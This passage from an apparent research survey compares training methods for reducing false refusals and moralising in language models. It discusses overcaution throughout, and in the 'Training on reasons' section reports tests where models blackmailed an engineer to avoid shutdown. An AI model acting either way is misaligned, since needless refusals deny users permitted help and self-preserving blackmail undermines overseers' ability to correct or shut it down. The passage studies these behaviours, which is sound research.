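Contrastive refinement raised compliance with harmless requests by 10 to 16 percentage points, and safety fell by at most two points. Adding the XSTest answers helped much less. One likely reason is that these 250 examples made up only about 1% of the fine-tuning data. Even after this training, the three models complied with only 74% to 84% of the XSTest questions they had trained on. The 248 examples in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* worked much better, but they replaced the general examples instead of being added to 20,000 of them.

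Contrastive refinement also reduced the spread of refusals to unrelated subjects. Lu and colleagues tracked the probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B assigned to a set of stock refusals. Ordinary refusal training raised this probability sharply even for 300 general requests from Alpaca, but when contrastive refinement came first, it rose only for harmful requests. This is some of the most direct evidence that a change in training can limit this spread, although it comes from one very small model.

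These gains came with drawbacks. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the ordinary answers of the refined Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B beat those of models that had only refusal training 46% of the time. Llama also lost up to six points on some knowledge tests. Lu and colleagues expected a small loss of knowledge because the method doesn't explicitly protect what the model already knows. They also measured compliance by searching for refusal phrases, which would miss most lecturing.

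### Reflecting before refusing

A model can also learn to consider what a request means before it decides whether to refuse. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tested this idea without further training, by telling five finished assistants to explain each question step by step before answering it. All five complied with more of XSTest's safe questions. For example, the rate rose from 52% to 68% in Google's Gemma 7B and from 87% to 93% in Llama 3.1 8B. The assistants still complied with no more than 1% of the harmful questions.

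They then built this reflection into training. They fine-tuned 15 base models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,800 ordinary examples and 200 refusals of harmful requests. In the new version of the data, each refusal began with a short reflection on the request, but the ordinary answers did not. Either GPT-4 or the base model wrote the reflections.

Training with reflections reduced false refusals, and reduced them more when GPT-4 wrote the reflections. Llama-2-70B complied with 64% of XSTest's safe questions after ordinary refusal training and 96% after training with GPT-4's reflections. Within a model family, larger models tended to benefit more. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

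The effect on safety depended on who wrote the reflections. The table shows how often four of the models complied with the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct, in per cent.

| Model | No reflection | Model's own reflections | GPT-4's reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Falcon-40B | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The models' own reflections made all four slightly less safe on this test, while reflections written by GPT-4 made only Falcon less safe. The differences are small, but a developer could avoid most of the risk by using a stronger model to write the reflections.

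Some of the improvement may come from the position of the refusal statement. Putting a reflection first moves that statement away from the start of the answer, and Kim and Kim found that this alone reduced false refusals. Their "Thank you for asking!" experiment suggests that the content of the opening probably matters too. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing real reflections with equally long and varied openings that say nothing about the request.

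Si and colleagues didn't measure tone, but their examples show some changes in manner. When every refusal in the training data included a reflection, Llama-2-7B answered a question about killing a Python process by first describing what the question asked. When only half of the refusals did, it began by saying that killing a process is "generally not recommended", then gave vague advice such as restarting the computer. The second answer has the disapproving tone of a refusal, though it isn't a plain refusal. Some current models reason separately before they answer, so they could reflect without starting every answer with a description of the question.

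### Rewarding the answer

Developers can also change what they reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes one way to do this. A language model checks whether short statements are true of each answer, such as that it contains an apology or insults the user, and the results contribute to the reward. The rules distinguish brief refusals, more sympathetic refusals and full answers. For example, a user who mentions suicide should get a sympathetic reply and encouragement to seek help, not a stock refusal.

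Several of the statements are about tone, including one about whether the answer criticises the user's request or values. Threats and insults are unacceptable in both kinds of refusal, and referring to a safety policy is undesirable even in a full answer. A developer can therefore discourage moralising directly, instead of hoping that human judges will mark it down. But these rules cover only the listed habits, and only in answers the developer checks.

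OpenAI later changed its safety training more fundamentally, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Refusal training had taught models to decide from the request whether to answer or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. OpenAI's o3 answered a neutrally phrased technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance, but refused a slightly more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

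The new method, called safe completion, judges the answer instead. In fine-tuning, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a limited answer without dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward for an answer is

r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s is its safety, both from 0 to 1. An answer can score well on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative.

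Suppose a user asks how car thieves work. Detailed instructions might be very helpful (h = 1) but unsafe (s = 0), so their reward is 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A general overview of well-known methods might get 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, the highest of the three. For a question about balloons, a full answer would get 1 and a bare refusal would still get only 0.1. The reward therefore discourages false refusals without requiring anyone to label the request as harmless.

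The method still depends on accurate safety scores. If the grader mistakenly gave a safety score of 0.3 to a full answer about balloons, the answer's reward would fall to 0.3, lower than that of a refusal that offered some useful suggestions and earned 0.4.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They graded four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. The safe-completion version gave fewer unsafe answers to requests that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and was about as safe as the other version on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers were more helpful, and its unsafe answers tended to be less severe.

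This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished products. OpenAI saw similar differences between o3 and GPT-5, but those models differed in many other ways. OpenAI had also relaxed its policy on questions about wrongdoing to allow general information it had previously disallowed, so some of GPT-5's extra helpfulness may come from the new policy.

The comparison graded safety and helpfulness, but not warmth or moralising. Bare refusals are less likely after this training, but the answers that replace them may have a recognisable style. In one published example, GPT-5 declined to give technical details about fireworks, then listed relevant standards and offered to draft a checklist. That is more useful than "I can't help with that", but much longer. If the model learned to add safety advice and offers of further help to ordinary answers, users might find these additions as tiresome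 as disclaimers.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on constructive refusals, which trains models to explain their refusals and suggest safer alternatives. The paper's own method keeps the decision to refuse but changes the content of the refusal, so it could improve the tone of a false refusal without preventing it.

### Training on reasons

Kim and Kim showed with rationale-only training that explanations can reduce false refusals. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic also studied explanations in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), but their aim was to stop models from taking harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

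In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in scenarios similar to the tests. The rate of harmful actions fell only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new answers using instructions that encouraged the model to be honest, work within society's rules and think about its role, and removed these instructions before training. The new answers discussed the model's ethical reasons more often, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. Examples of good behaviour therefore taught the model more when they included the reasons for it.

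Another dataset, made up of conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, looked much less like the tests. Yet three million tokens of it worked about as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the tests. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the rate of harmful actions was 19%.

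The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems. Training on a large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvements from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results concern harmful actions, knowledge of the constitution and a general assessment of the models' behaviour. They don't show how often the models refused harmless requests or whether their tone changed, but they support the constitution's claim that narrow training can affect a model's behaviour more widely.

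Teaching a model the reasons for refusing could reduce false refusals or increase them. A model that understands why it shouldn't help a burglar has a better basis for answering a locksmith. But if reasons make a lesson spread further, a model taught an overcautious reason, such as "any risk to the user is unacceptable", might also apply it to cooking, sport and satire. Anthropic seems to have considered this problem. In its instructions for reviewing the documents, it tells Claude that refusing to engage with an ambiguous situation is often the worse choice.

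One published example suggests this data could affect tone. In it, a security specialist asks what limit to set on automatic defences for a power grid. The assistant says it shouldn't be the one to recommend a number, then discusses the considerations at length. Some users would find this thoughtful and others evasive. A single conversation can't show how the trained model behaves, but it does give researchers a reason to measure directness as well as harmful actions.

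### Declining with a joke

A model can be trained to refuse without sounding stern. In *HumorReject*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained two assistants, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to respond to harmful requests with jokes. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama gave a recipe for "Laughing Powder" made from tickles and giggles.

The training used 400 pairs of answers, meant to teach the models to respond to harmful requests with jokes and to harmless ones normally. For each of 200 harmful requests, the better answer was a joke written by GPT-4o and the worse one was a harmful answer. For each of 200 ordinary requests from Alpaca, the better answer was a normal one and the worse one was a joke.

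The trained Llama responded to 95 of 100 harmful requests with a joke and directly refused only two. All 100 responses were safe, compared with 97 before training. A 2025 preprint of the study reports that compliance with the 250 safe XSTest questions fell from 95.2% to 94.8% in Llama, a difference of one question, and from 97.2% to 94.0% in Mistral. The method didn't reduce false refusals, but the original assistants made few. Two other safety methods, tested on the same models, lowered XSTest compliance to between 26% and 72%.

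To test whether a harmful request affected the next task, the researchers also put a harmful instruction before each of 500 questions from MMLU, the general knowledge exam. The joking version of Mistral scored 45.4%, the same as the original assistant. A version trained with Circuit Breakers scored 47.4% on the exam questions alone but 0% when a harmful instruction came first. The choice of safety training can therefore determine whether a sensitive subject disrupts unrelated work in the same conversation.

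It is less clear whether the humour itself spread to harmless requests, because Wu and colleagues measured how often the models joked only in response to harmful ones. The MMLU scores make frequent joking on exam questions unlikely, because a joke would usually be marked wrong, but we can infer little from them about joking in emails, stories or advice. On XSTest, a joke in place of an answer might have counted as compliance if the grader looked only for refusals.

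The training could also make a model less funny when humour is welcome, since half of the pairs marked a joke as the worse answer to a harmless request. If the model learned this too broadly, it might write a dull wedding speech while still answering requests about bombs with jokes. Researchers could test this by asking the models for jokes and light-hearted writing before and after training. They could also train a version without the 200 ordinary requests to see whether the joking spread to all its answers.

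Jokes are also a poor response to some harmful requests. A person who asks for ways to hurt themselves needs sympathy and practical help. Wu and colleagues say they chose the jokes carefully to avoid trivialising serious concerns, but a model could still respond to a new situation with an unsuitable joke.

### Changing the model's internal activity

*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, presented at ICML in 2026, describes a method in which researchers identify directions in a model's activations that represent unwanted concepts. They remove those directions while the model learns a task, so it has to learn the task without relying on those concepts. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment without changing the training data or making the model worse at the task.

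The same idea might limit the spread of refusals. If a model tends to learn to refuse by becoming generally timid, removing a direction for timidity during training might make it learn a narrower rule. But researchers would first have to find such a direction, and the result on misalignment doesn't show that the idea would work for refusals or tone.

Other methods correct a model after it has learned to refuse. Wang, Hu and colleagues proposed finding a direction for false refusals and removing it from the model's activations. The directions for false refusals and for refusals of harmful requests overlap by different amounts in different models, so removing the first may also affect how a model refuses harmful requests.

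When Lu and colleagues compared this method with their own, it reduced false refusals in one of their three models but gave mixed or worse results in the other two. Safety changed little in two of the models and improved in the smallest, but the quality of ordinary answers fell in all three. Lu and colleagues chose the settings, and a better choice of direction might have helped. Still, their results show that a correction aimed at refusals can also affect other answers.

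*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) distinguishes remedies that change a model's training from those that act while it is answering, such as removing directions from its activations or changing the probabilities of its next words. The second kind is useful when a developer can't retrain the model, but it leaves the learned tendency in the model's parameters, so the tendency may return when the correction is switched off.

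### Comparing the remedies

The table compares the remedies that researchers tested on both harmless and harmful requests. Each entry describes the change from a model without the remedy.

| Remedy | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| FalseReject data | fewer refusals | similar safety |
| Contrastive refinement | fewer refusals | similar or better safety |
| Reflection written by GPT-4 | fewer refusals | similar safety in most models |
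| Safe completion | more helpful answers | similar safety, better on ambiguous requests |
| Declining with jokes | similar or slightly more refusals | slightly better safety |

The sizes of the improvements can't be compared fairly because the starting points were so different. Llama-2-70B had a compliance rate of 64% on XSTest before training with reflections, while the assistants in *HumorReject* started above 95% and could hardly improve.

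Safe completion has the best evidence for commercial models, since OpenAI tested it in a controlled experiment on real conversations and then used it in GPT-5. Training with reflections worked in models with up to 70 billion parameters, but Si and colleagues didn't test whether the benefit would last after preference training. The experiments on contrastive refinement and jokes used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Lu and colleagues say their findings need to be confirmed in larger models.

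None of these comparisons measured warmth, moralising or humour in answers to ordinary requests. Several of the remedies could change them, because they teach the model to explain, reflect, suggest alternatives or joke. Checking would require little new training, because Lu and colleagues, Si and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues have already trained pairs of models that differ only in the remedy. They could give both models the same requests for recipes, condolence letters and wedding speeches, and ask people to rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
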